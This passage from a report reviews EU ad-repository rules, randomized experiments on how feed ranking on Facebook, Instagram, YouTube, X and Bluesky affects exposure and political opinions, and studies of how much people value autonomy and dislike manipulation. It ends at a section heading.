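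X's repository contains unusually revealing information, but it was also hard to use, which is partly why X became the first company fined under the Act. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three violations. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that one violation was that the repository was not transparent enough and could not be accessed reliably.

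The Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok on the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok will publish each advertisement as users saw it, update the repository within 24 hours, and disclose the advertiser's targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached. MediaPost reported that TikTok had two to twelve months to make these changes, depending on the measure.

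ChatGPT must meet the Act's rules on advertising transparency by the end of December 2026 (Rijo, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission has only recently begun work on detailed guidelines for ad repositories, and asked for evidence by 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation*, 2026). In October, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concluded that the Act had so far failed to make it clearer how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm.

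People see a newspaper's advertisements without trying, but somebody has to search even a well-run repository, and few financial advisers will take the time. Repositories also miss a lot of promotion by influencers. TikTok's repository includes influencers' promotional videos only if their creators label them, and just 14 of the 237 promotional videos that reached Solarova and colleagues' younger accounts were labelled.

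The last gap is the most serious for exploitation. A repository records the advertiser's targeting choices, but not how the platform's algorithm influences who sees an advertisement. If a lender advertises to all adults and the algorithm learns that people in debt click most, the record will show no targeting. A breakdown by age, gender and country won't reveal the pattern either.

### The case for targeting

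Targeting can spare people irrelevant advertisements, and Milano and colleagues accept that it may improve access to relevant products and information. It can also make advertising affordable for small businesses. Suppose a violin repairer has $100 to spend. Untargeted advertising costs $5 per thousand views, and one viewer in 1,000 plays the violin, so the repairer reaches 20 violinists. Targeted advertising costs four times as much, but one viewer in 20 plays, so the repairer reaches 250. These figures are invented, and real prices could make the advantage much smaller. But a ban or strict quota on targeting would probably hurt the repairer more than a car manufacturer, which can sell to almost anyone.

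Experiments by Imana and colleagues give some evidence that limits on delivery can raise advertisers' costs, although their alternative method shows that the size of the increase depends on the design. They also found that the settlement's terms would allow Meta to apply its system only to small advertisers. If it did, businesses like the repairer's would pay the whole cost.

Privacy is another reason for caution. Someone who receives advertisements for debt advice or HIV treatment may not want anyone else to see them. Opening up personal contexts could expose the people the civic model is meant to protect, especially if the records describe very small groups. Publishing totals for large groups reduces this risk but also hides some of the patterns investigators need to find.

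These objections are strongest against bans and quotas and weakest against public repositories. The violin repairer could still reach 250 violinists if the advertisement also appeared in a repository, and none of them would have to reveal that they had seen it.

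## Turning feed algorithms on and off: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X

Users cannot see each other's feeds or what their own would look like without ranking. To test whether ranking narrows what people see and changes what they think, researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users and run automated accounts on YouTube.

### What a random switch can measure

Comparing people who already use different feeds would be misleading. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans who had chosen X's chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than those on the ranked feed. Those differences, rather than the feed, could explain any difference in their politics. When researchers assign feeds at random, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference comes from the feeds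 or from chance.

A randomized trial can still miss effects that built up before it began. Suppose ranking leads a woman to follow ten angry commentators over five years. If researchers then give her a chronological feed for three months, she will still see all ten, and she may keep the opinions she formed while reading them. Even if her opinions don't change during the trial, the algorithm may have influenced them earlier.

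We also learn little from these trials about people outside them. Changing a few thousand feeds doesn't affect what politicians and newspapers post, but changing everyone's feed might, because people who post for attention would adapt. Users also pass on what they read. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians bring what happens on X into news coverage and parliamentary debates. If ranking influences people that way, it influences both groups in a trial, so comparing them won't reveal the effect.

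### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics worked with Meta to run several large trials on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, and Meta could not block publication of the results. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

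People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform. The table uses figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) to show how their Facebook feeds changed.

| Content on Facebook | Average share of feed | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15% |
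| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +69% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Facebook users with the chronological feed also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's ranking had therefore narrowed what they saw, while also keeping out some untrustworthy content. But switching feeds did not significantly change their political knowledge, how far apart they stood on issues, or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

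Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly. They began with data on all active adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Most of this content was not political, since news and political posts each made up about 7 per cent of the median user's feed.

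For three months, the researchers then pushed all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers.

| Source of content | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A change of that size would move a typical person about five places in a group of 100. People reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests they missed the ones they no longer saw.

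In a third experiment, removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, and again their political attitudes did not clearly change.

These results are strong evidence about three months in the middle of an election, when many people had already made up their minds, but weaker evidence about the years before. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but they call for experiments on new users. They also warn that adding like-minded content might increase polarisation more than removing such content reduces it. They chose not to test this, for ethical reasons.

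### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook, intended to limit false claims of election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent around that time.

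In the experiment, the chronological feed had 1.69 times as much untrustworthy content as the ranked one. If the emergency changes cut such content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent for the whole experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ratio without them would have been 1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28. Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by much less than the experiment suggested. This estimate is rough, partly because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

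Outsiders cannot do much better, because Meta has not published the full list of changes or their dates. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, describes only 12 of the 63 measures. One of the 12 measures demoted posts containing phrases linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta switched it off on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that the researchers had not discussed the changes widely, although Facebook had announced that it was making some (Courthouse News). Guess and colleagues stand by their results and had cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

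The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also matters for the findings about their opinions. If Meta had made the ranked feed unusually mild, comparing it with a chronological feed could miss an effect that Facebook's usual ranking has on opinions.

### YouTube: bots and an imitation of the site

On YouTube, much of the concern has been that recommendations lead people towards extreme political videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared what real people watched with what they would have seen by following the recommendations:

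1. Four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person watched, so YouTube has the same record of each.
2. One account carries on with the next 60 videos that the person chose.
3. The other three follow recommendations instead. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks from the sidebar at random, and one picks from the homepage at random.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos are. They treat the gap between the first account and the others as the person's own preference.

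The first experiment used 125 viewing histories, 93 of which included substantial far-right content. The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

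Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences matter most and that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderates what they watch. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence about people who look for extreme videos. If three of 30 videos in the sidebar are extreme, an account that picks at random will watch one about a tenth of the time, but an enthusiast can pick one every time. The enthusiast's real history may also include videos that YouTube recommended, so the gap does not measure preference alone. The results apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce harmful recommendations.

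In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied changes in people's opinions, which can't be measured with automated accounts. They built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, continuing for up to five videos. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others got three.

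The one-sided recommendations led liberals to pick liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than balanced recommendations did, and conservatives to pick conservative ones 12 points more often. Their opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the few significant ones were between 0.03 and 0.05. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step on each five-point question.

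But the change in viewing was also very small. Participants made only four choices, so an increase of 12 points means that a conservative watched about half a video more from their own side. The opening video, which the researchers assigned at random to moderates, had a larger effect on opinions in some experiments. Political videos can therefore persuade people, at least briefly, but this change in recommendations was probably too weak to make much difference.

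The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. People watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and for some of them the videos became steadily more extreme. This did not substantially change attitudes either. But the average session in these experiments lasted about 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

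### Turning on X's algorithm

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram only turned the ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues could also turn it on, because X let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the final sample had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one.

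The table shows how the people who switched differed from those who started with the same feed and kept it, in percentage points.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
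| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The plausible range is wide, from 0.04 to 0.21, because only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed.

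Chance alone is unlikely to explain why turning the algorithm on had a significant effect and turning it off did not. A significant effect in only one group does not prove that the two effects differ, but if turning the algorithm off had simply undone the effect of turning it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12. It moved by +0.02, and this estimate is fairly precise because the second group was three times as large.

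Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly changed which party people identified with, their affective polarisation or their well-being. The algorithm seems to have influenced opinions on particular issues but not political identity. Opinions changed mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed, and an AI model labelled those posts.

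| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranking favoured conservative posts, but liberal ones still outnumbered them by almost two to one. News changed the most, losing more than half its share. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that more radical voices fill the gap that traditional media leave. The experiment cannot show whether opinions shifted because people saw more conservative posts or because they saw less news, since both happened at once.

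Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds on X, compared with 5.4 per cent in their chronological feeds. These figures do not suggest that the algorithm showed people only their own side's views. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a reanalysis of the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected for their Twitter audit. In a balanced sample of 376 people, the ranked feeds divided slightly less along party lines than the chronological ones. But the ranked feeds drew on about half as many accounts, and Elon Musk's posts appeared in 179 people's ranked feeds, compared with 94 people's chronological feeds.

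### Why turning it off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The ranked feed shows users posts by strangers, including conservative activists, and some users follow those activists. If these users then switch to the chronological feed, they stop being shown new strangers but still see posts from the activists they already follow.

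The data fit this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been about 9 percentage points higher than if they had never switched. People who left the ranked feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

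This may partly explain the results from Facebook, where most participants had used the ranked feed for years. But no one in the X experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect by comparing two different groups. Also, only 556 of the participants who began with the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so an increase of 3.7 percentage points in one half of that group is about ten people.

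The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But the researchers acknowledge that people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently for reasons a survey doesn't record. Many of them had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment may not show how it affects someone using it for the first time.

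### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed only one thing. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent the posts in each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

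After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with the extension pushing hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension added more hostile posts to other participants' feeds for a week. The table compares each group with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
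| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues say that the changes in warmth equal about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. That comparison makes a small, uncertain effect sound larger than it is. The increase of 2.1 degrees could plausibly be as little as 0.2 or as much as 4.1, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The emotional effects were gone by the survey taken after the experiment. Still, the two experiments produced opposite effects of similar size, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

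Removing hostile posts had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. A platform might therefore be able to remove such posts without losing much engagement, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop.

Researchers led by William Brady at Northwestern University built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create them. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological one, or a "diversified extremity" feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and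 nearly 80 per cent more after it.

The engagement feed also distorted people's impressions of each other. Users saw their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts and made these impressions more accurate. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than engagement-feed users did.

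The feed demoted people who post constantly, but it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, which requires a judgement about what counts as toxic or constructive. Brady was therefore not quite right when he told Kellogg Insight, in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself", only evening out the influence of different users. Because the feed also ranked posts by their content, the result is not evidence that limiting extreme users would be enough on its own. Bluesky's users also lean left, so there may have been less conflict between parties than on X.

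*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Of ten outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, three changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform, and time spent there. Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but not on X, and that one of the researchers said they did not know why. Stafford speculates that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief.

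### Why the results differ

These findings seem hard to reconcile at first. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed users' policy opinions but not their feelings about the other party, while one week with fewer hostile posts did change those feelings. Three months of a different feed on Facebook changed neither.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Political opinions | Feelings about the other party |
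|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking turned off | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided videos | About 23 minutes | Little change | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking turned on | 7 weeks | More conservative | No clear change |
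| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking turned off | 7 weeks | No clear change | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Not a main outcome | Slightly warmer |

The amount of hostile content each experiment removed may explain part of the difference. Nyhan and colleagues' participants saw about 267 posts a day, about eight of them uncivil, and the change to their feeds removed roughly one of those. Participants in the experiment on hostile posts saw about 158 posts a day on X, about 17 of them hostile, and the extension removed around 15. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the second removed much more of it. Political posts were also more common on X, making up nearly half of those Gauthier and colleagues recorded, compared with 13.5 per cent in the Facebook experiment.

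Switching an algorithm on can also have a different effect from switching it off, but this isn't always so. With the extension, removing hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding them. Unlike a chronological feed, the extension demoted a hostile post even when the user followed its author. Turning off an algorithm may therefore do little if people already follow the accounts it favours, while reranking the posts themselves can still have an effect.

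The longer experiments did not produce larger effects, but they also changed different things, so the comparison is weak evidence about duration. None lasted longer than three months. The experiments also measured different outcomes. People may have held their party loyalties for decades, but few would have had a settled view of the Trump investigations in the summer of 2023. Guess and colleagues did measure opinions on issues, so the choice of outcome cannot explain the whole difference between the platforms. That difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the effect of turning on X's algorithm was about as large as the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook.

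The studies therefore do not support a single conclusion about feed algorithms. Their results make it unlikely that a few months of ranking transforms most adults' politics, but ranking could still influence people gradually over years or affect a few people more strongly.

### Exploited reactions or editorial slant

If X's ranking makes people more conservative, the company may be exploiting a weakness by promoting whatever provokes a reaction, which in 2023 may have favoured conservative accounts. Or it may have favoured conservative views deliberately, as a newspaper might. If a liberal post and a conservative post had the same predicted likes and replies, a ranking based purely on engagement would score them equally, while one slanted towards conservative views would score the conservative post higher.

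Gauthier and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift could be a by-product of competition for attention. Efstratiou and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Twitter's ranking gave right-leaning accounts more visibility than left-leaning ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts.

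That does not entirely clear the company of bias. If the owner's attention makes an account more visible, and he gives it mostly to one side, his preferences influence the feed even if the code doesn't refer to politics. However, Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment that Twitter staff and outside academics ran on about two million users before Musk bought the company. It found that the ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, so his takeover cannot be the whole explanation.

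It is also uncertain whether hostility increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is evidence against the simplest account of exploitation, in which people cannot help reacting to abuse. Users may still have lingered on hostile posts without liking or sharing them.

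A change in someone's political views is also not in itself a loss of welfare. A person might come to care more about inflation because X's algorithm exploited their anger or because it showed them a good argument, and their survey answers would be the same either way. The Bluesky experiment comes closer to measuring exploitation because it measured whether people enjoyed the platform. After the election, people with the engagement feed enjoyed it less than those with the diversified feed, but they did not post, like or share significantly more or less. A company that recorded only those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment.

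## How people value not being manipulated

Someone can enjoy an evening of videos and still be angry to learn how the app kept them watching. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that people may suffer from knowing or suspecting that a system is exploiting their irrationality, and may try to avoid it, but they did not measure this. Experiments on advertising, savings and delegation give some idea of how much people mind, although few of them involve manipulation.

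### What manipulation can cost

The most obvious harm of manipulation is that it can lead people to make bad choices. They may also feel distress or lose trust when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they were manipulated. They may object to the way someone influenced them even if the choice was good. For example, a woman whose bank frightens her into taking out a sensible pension might be glad of the pension and still resent the bank.

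Suppose a video app recommends a documentary that is worth 5 more to a viewer than anything else he could do with the time. There is a 50 per cent chance that he suspects the app of waiting until he was tired and easy to persuade. If he does, the suspicion costs him 12 in annoyance and lost trust. On average, the recommendation is worth

5 − 0.5 × 12 = −1

He is worse off even though the app picked a good film. He would break even if the chance of suspicion were 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The app records that he finished the film whether or not he suspects anything.

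This sum leaves out any objection he has to manipulation that he never notices. A fuller version is

value = v − q × c − m

where v is what the item is worth to him, q is the chance that he suspects manipulation, c is what the suspicion costs him, and m is the weight he gives to not being manipulated, whether or not he finds out. A bad choice makes v negative. The figure of 12 is invented, and it is large for an evening's viewing. It may also include part of m already, since people who discover manipulation are often upset precisely because they object to it.

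Users can also wrongly suspect an honest app of manipulation. If a fifth of viewers do, the average value of the documentary falls from 5 to 2.6. Manipulative companies that create this suspicion can therefore make honest ones less valuable to their users.

### Telling people how an advertisement reached them

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John tested how people react when they learn how a company used their data. They first asked 149 people whether Facebook should target advertisements in each of 30 ways. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated methods that used their activity on the same website 4.58 on average, and those that used their activity elsewhere 3.05. They also preferred advertisements based on what they had said about themselves (4.08) to ones based on the company's guesses (3.11). Kim and colleagues think people expect companies to follow the same social norms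 as people do. You might tell two friends that you are trying to lose weight, but you would mind if one told the other, or if a friend guessed it and said so.

In the next experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an advertisement for a made-up online bookshop. The researchers told everyone that the advertisement was targeted, but varied the explanation beside it.

| Explanation beside the advertisement | Interest in the shop (1–7) |
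|---|---|
| None | 3.87 |
| Based on clicks on this website | 3.56 |
| Based on clicks on another website | 2.83 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but tracking across websites clearly put people off. In a separate test, people expected the advertisement to suit them equally well with either explanation. They therefore seem to have lost interest because they objected to the tracking, not because they thought the shop was a worse match.

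Explanations could also help the advertiser. On a reward site for members of a loyalty scheme, Kim and colleagues changed the heading of a list from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" for a random half of 9,079 users. The chance of a click rose from about 9 to 10 per cent, and people spent roughly a third more time and money on the recommended items. On a second site, mentioning what users had shared about themselves raised clicks from 8 to 12 per cent but had no clear effect on spending. They attribute these gains to members' trust in the schemes, though they did not vary trust. The new headings may also have worked just by telling people that the site had picked the items for them.

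These experiments test responses to online tracking, which is related to manipulation but distinct from it. A company can track someone across the web and then show them a straightforward advertisement, and it can manipulate people without knowing anything about them. The experiments also measured interest in a product rather than distress, so a one-point drop on the scale can't be converted into a figure like the 12 in the example.

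The results suggest that a company may gain by prominently describing methods people accept, but does better to put the description behind a small button when people dislike its methods. If companies follow these incentives, voluntary disclosure would leave out much of what people most want to know.

### Refusing a helpful push

Pushing people towards a good option can make them reject it. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a job that let them put up to 8 per cent of their salary into a savings account with an attractive interest rate. Some students could join a plan that saved the full 8 per cent automatically. Others learned that the government had required employers to enrol them in the same plan, but they could leave.

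Automatic enrolment usually increases saving because many people never get round to leaving. Among these students, it did the opposite.

| Share who would be in the plan | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they had to join it themselves | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| If the government enrolled them | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| If the government enrolled them and the survey first asked how they felt about that | 42% | 70% | 60% |

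Some students apparently turned down a plan they would otherwise have chosen. If the plan was good for them, their objection to the process led to a bad choice. But they may also have inferred something about the plan from the government's wish to put them in it. The savings plan was imaginary, so students lost nothing by refusing it. Arad and Rubinstein also note that their result differs from that of Loewenstein and colleagues, who found that alerting people to a default did not change what they did.

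In another scenario, closer to manipulation, the students imagined that certain background music unconsciously led people to avoid unhealthy food, and that the government required workplace cafeterias to play it. No more than 4 per cent in any country disagreed with the goal of healthier eating, but 31 per cent of Americans, 35 per cent of Germans and 45 per cent of Israelis disliked the policy. Between 55 and 67 per cent preferred green labels on healthy food even if the labels worked less well than the music.

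That is fairly direct evidence that people will accept a worse result to avoid hidden influence. In Germany and Israel, opposition to the music correlated most strongly with the view that a government should not influence personal decisions without people's knowledge (0.45 and 0.47). In the United States, this correlation was weaker (0.22). Opposition there correlated about as strongly with the worry that people would stop taking responsibility for their health, and with the worry that the government would go on to use such methods for goals people disagree about.

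About half of the students who did not oppose the music were also concerned about manipulation. They seem to have thought manipulation mattered, but less than better health. Opposition also depended on who introduced the music. It fell in Israel and the United States, though not in Germany, when employers did so instead of the government. People's objections to a government's influence may therefore be a poor guide to how they feel about a video app.

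Arad and Rubinstein could not ask the students about the music without telling them about it. Any researcher who asks people what they think of a hidden influence has the same problem, because describing the influence reveals it.

### Paying to make one's own decisions

If people dislike manipulation partly because they want their decisions to be their own, they should be willing to give something up to keep control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this in a game between a "principal" and an "agent". One of them had to choose between two versions of a project and decide how much costly effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely, and both players' earnings depended on the result. The measurement had three steps:

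1. The principal stated the least effort from the agent for which she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level, keeping the decision and handing it over are worth the same to her.
2. Each option amounts to a lottery, with known chances of known payments. Later, the researchers showed her the two lotteries without mentioning the game and asked what each was worth to her.
3. If she cared only about money, she would give both the same value. If she valued the lottery from handing over the decision more highly, the difference is what she had been willing to sacrifice to stay in charge.

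On average, principals gave up control only when the lottery from handing over the decision was worth 16.7 per cent more to them than the lottery from deciding themselves. Someone whose own decision led to a lottery worth $10 would have wanted one worth about $11.67 before handing it over. The extra amount grew with the stakes, so people were not just giving up a small fixed sum for the pleasure of taking part.

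The principal's decision also affected the agent's earnings, so some of the 16.7 per cent may reflect a taste for power over others. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp studied decisions that affected only the participant. They first found two lotteries that each participant liked about equally, so that choosing between them brought no other advantage. They then asked what the participant would pay to pick one personally instead of having someone else pick.

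Of the 1,422 participants, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay *not* to choose. On average, participants would pay 5 per cent of the lottery's value to choose. That average fell by half when a coin toss, instead of another person, would decide for them. People seem to mind losing a decision to someone else more than losing it to chance. It is hard to tell which case a recommender is closer to, because it is a machine designed by a company with its own interests.

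For the minority who pay to avoid choosing, an app that starts the next video by itself may be a convenience, provided it chooses well. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz) found that a preference for making one's own choices is widespread in nine countries, but differs starkly between them. People may also care more about making a choice themselves than about keeping others out of it. In an experiment on pay, *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020) found that most people would not pay to reduce other people's interference when they had nothing else to gain from it, though a minority gave up a meaningful part of their earnings to do so.

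These three teams studied who makes a decision, not manipulation, which leaves the decision with the person but interferes with how they make it. A diner may be happy to let a waiter choose the meal but angry to learn that the waiter recommended the fish because it was about to go off. So neither 5 nor 16.7 per cent measures what people would pay to avoid being manipulated. But the experiments show that many people will pay for a process they prefer even when it doesn't improve the result, which makes it more plausible that m is above zero.

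### Users who train their feeds

People who suspect that an app is tracking their behavior can change how they act on it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many clicked on posts to get more like them, or quickly skipped posts to get fewer like them. The paper opens with a design student who skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping that Douyin will offer her something different. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues review describe people who withhold likes or ignore posts they enjoy for similar reasons.

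Suspicion of the platform is only one reason people train their feeds. Li and colleagues' interviewees mostly wanted more varied or more relevant posts, although earlier research also describes people's discomfort at feeling that algorithms are "spying" on their thoughts.

People who change their behaviour to influence a recommender can mislead it, whatever their motive. Suppose a woman would finish eight out of ten cookery videos if she watched only for pleasure. She worries that the app will soon show her nothing else, so she skips half of the ones she would have enjoyed. The app records that she finished four out of ten, as it would if she had lost half her interest in cooking. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot separate a person's values from their errors using behaviour alone. In this case, the observer also needs to know what she believes about the algorithm.

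Her behaviour also affects other people, because recommenders make predictions for each user from the records of similar users. If a fifth of cookery fans do as she does, the group's recorded rate falls from 80 to 72 per cent. The error is small for the others but large for her, and she has also missed four videos she would have liked.

Li and colleagues note that algorithms may misread such behaviour and become less accurate, but they did not measure how often this happens. The same behaviour can also make the data more informative. They describe a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users choose carefully at first because they know their choices will affect later recommendations, and this helps the system tell different tastes apart. For example, a new user of a music app who likes both pop and Bulgarian folk songs might play only the folk songs in the first week, since almost everyone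 plays pop. The system would have an incomplete record of what the user likes, but it could use that record to learn how their taste differs from most people's.

People also have to guess how a system uses their behaviour, and some uses are easier to guess than others. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) told participants that a statistical model would use their answers to a survey about themselves to set the price of a product. Participants altered their answers, and did so more successfully when the survey and the product concerned similar things. When the connection was weaker, they asked for less privacy and made worse decisions about it. The participants knew about the model, so the study is related to manipulation but not a direct test of it. Still, it suggests that people protect themselves least well where the use of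 their data is hardest to guess, such as when a system might infer from their scrolling that they are tired.

### Manipulation that nobody discovers

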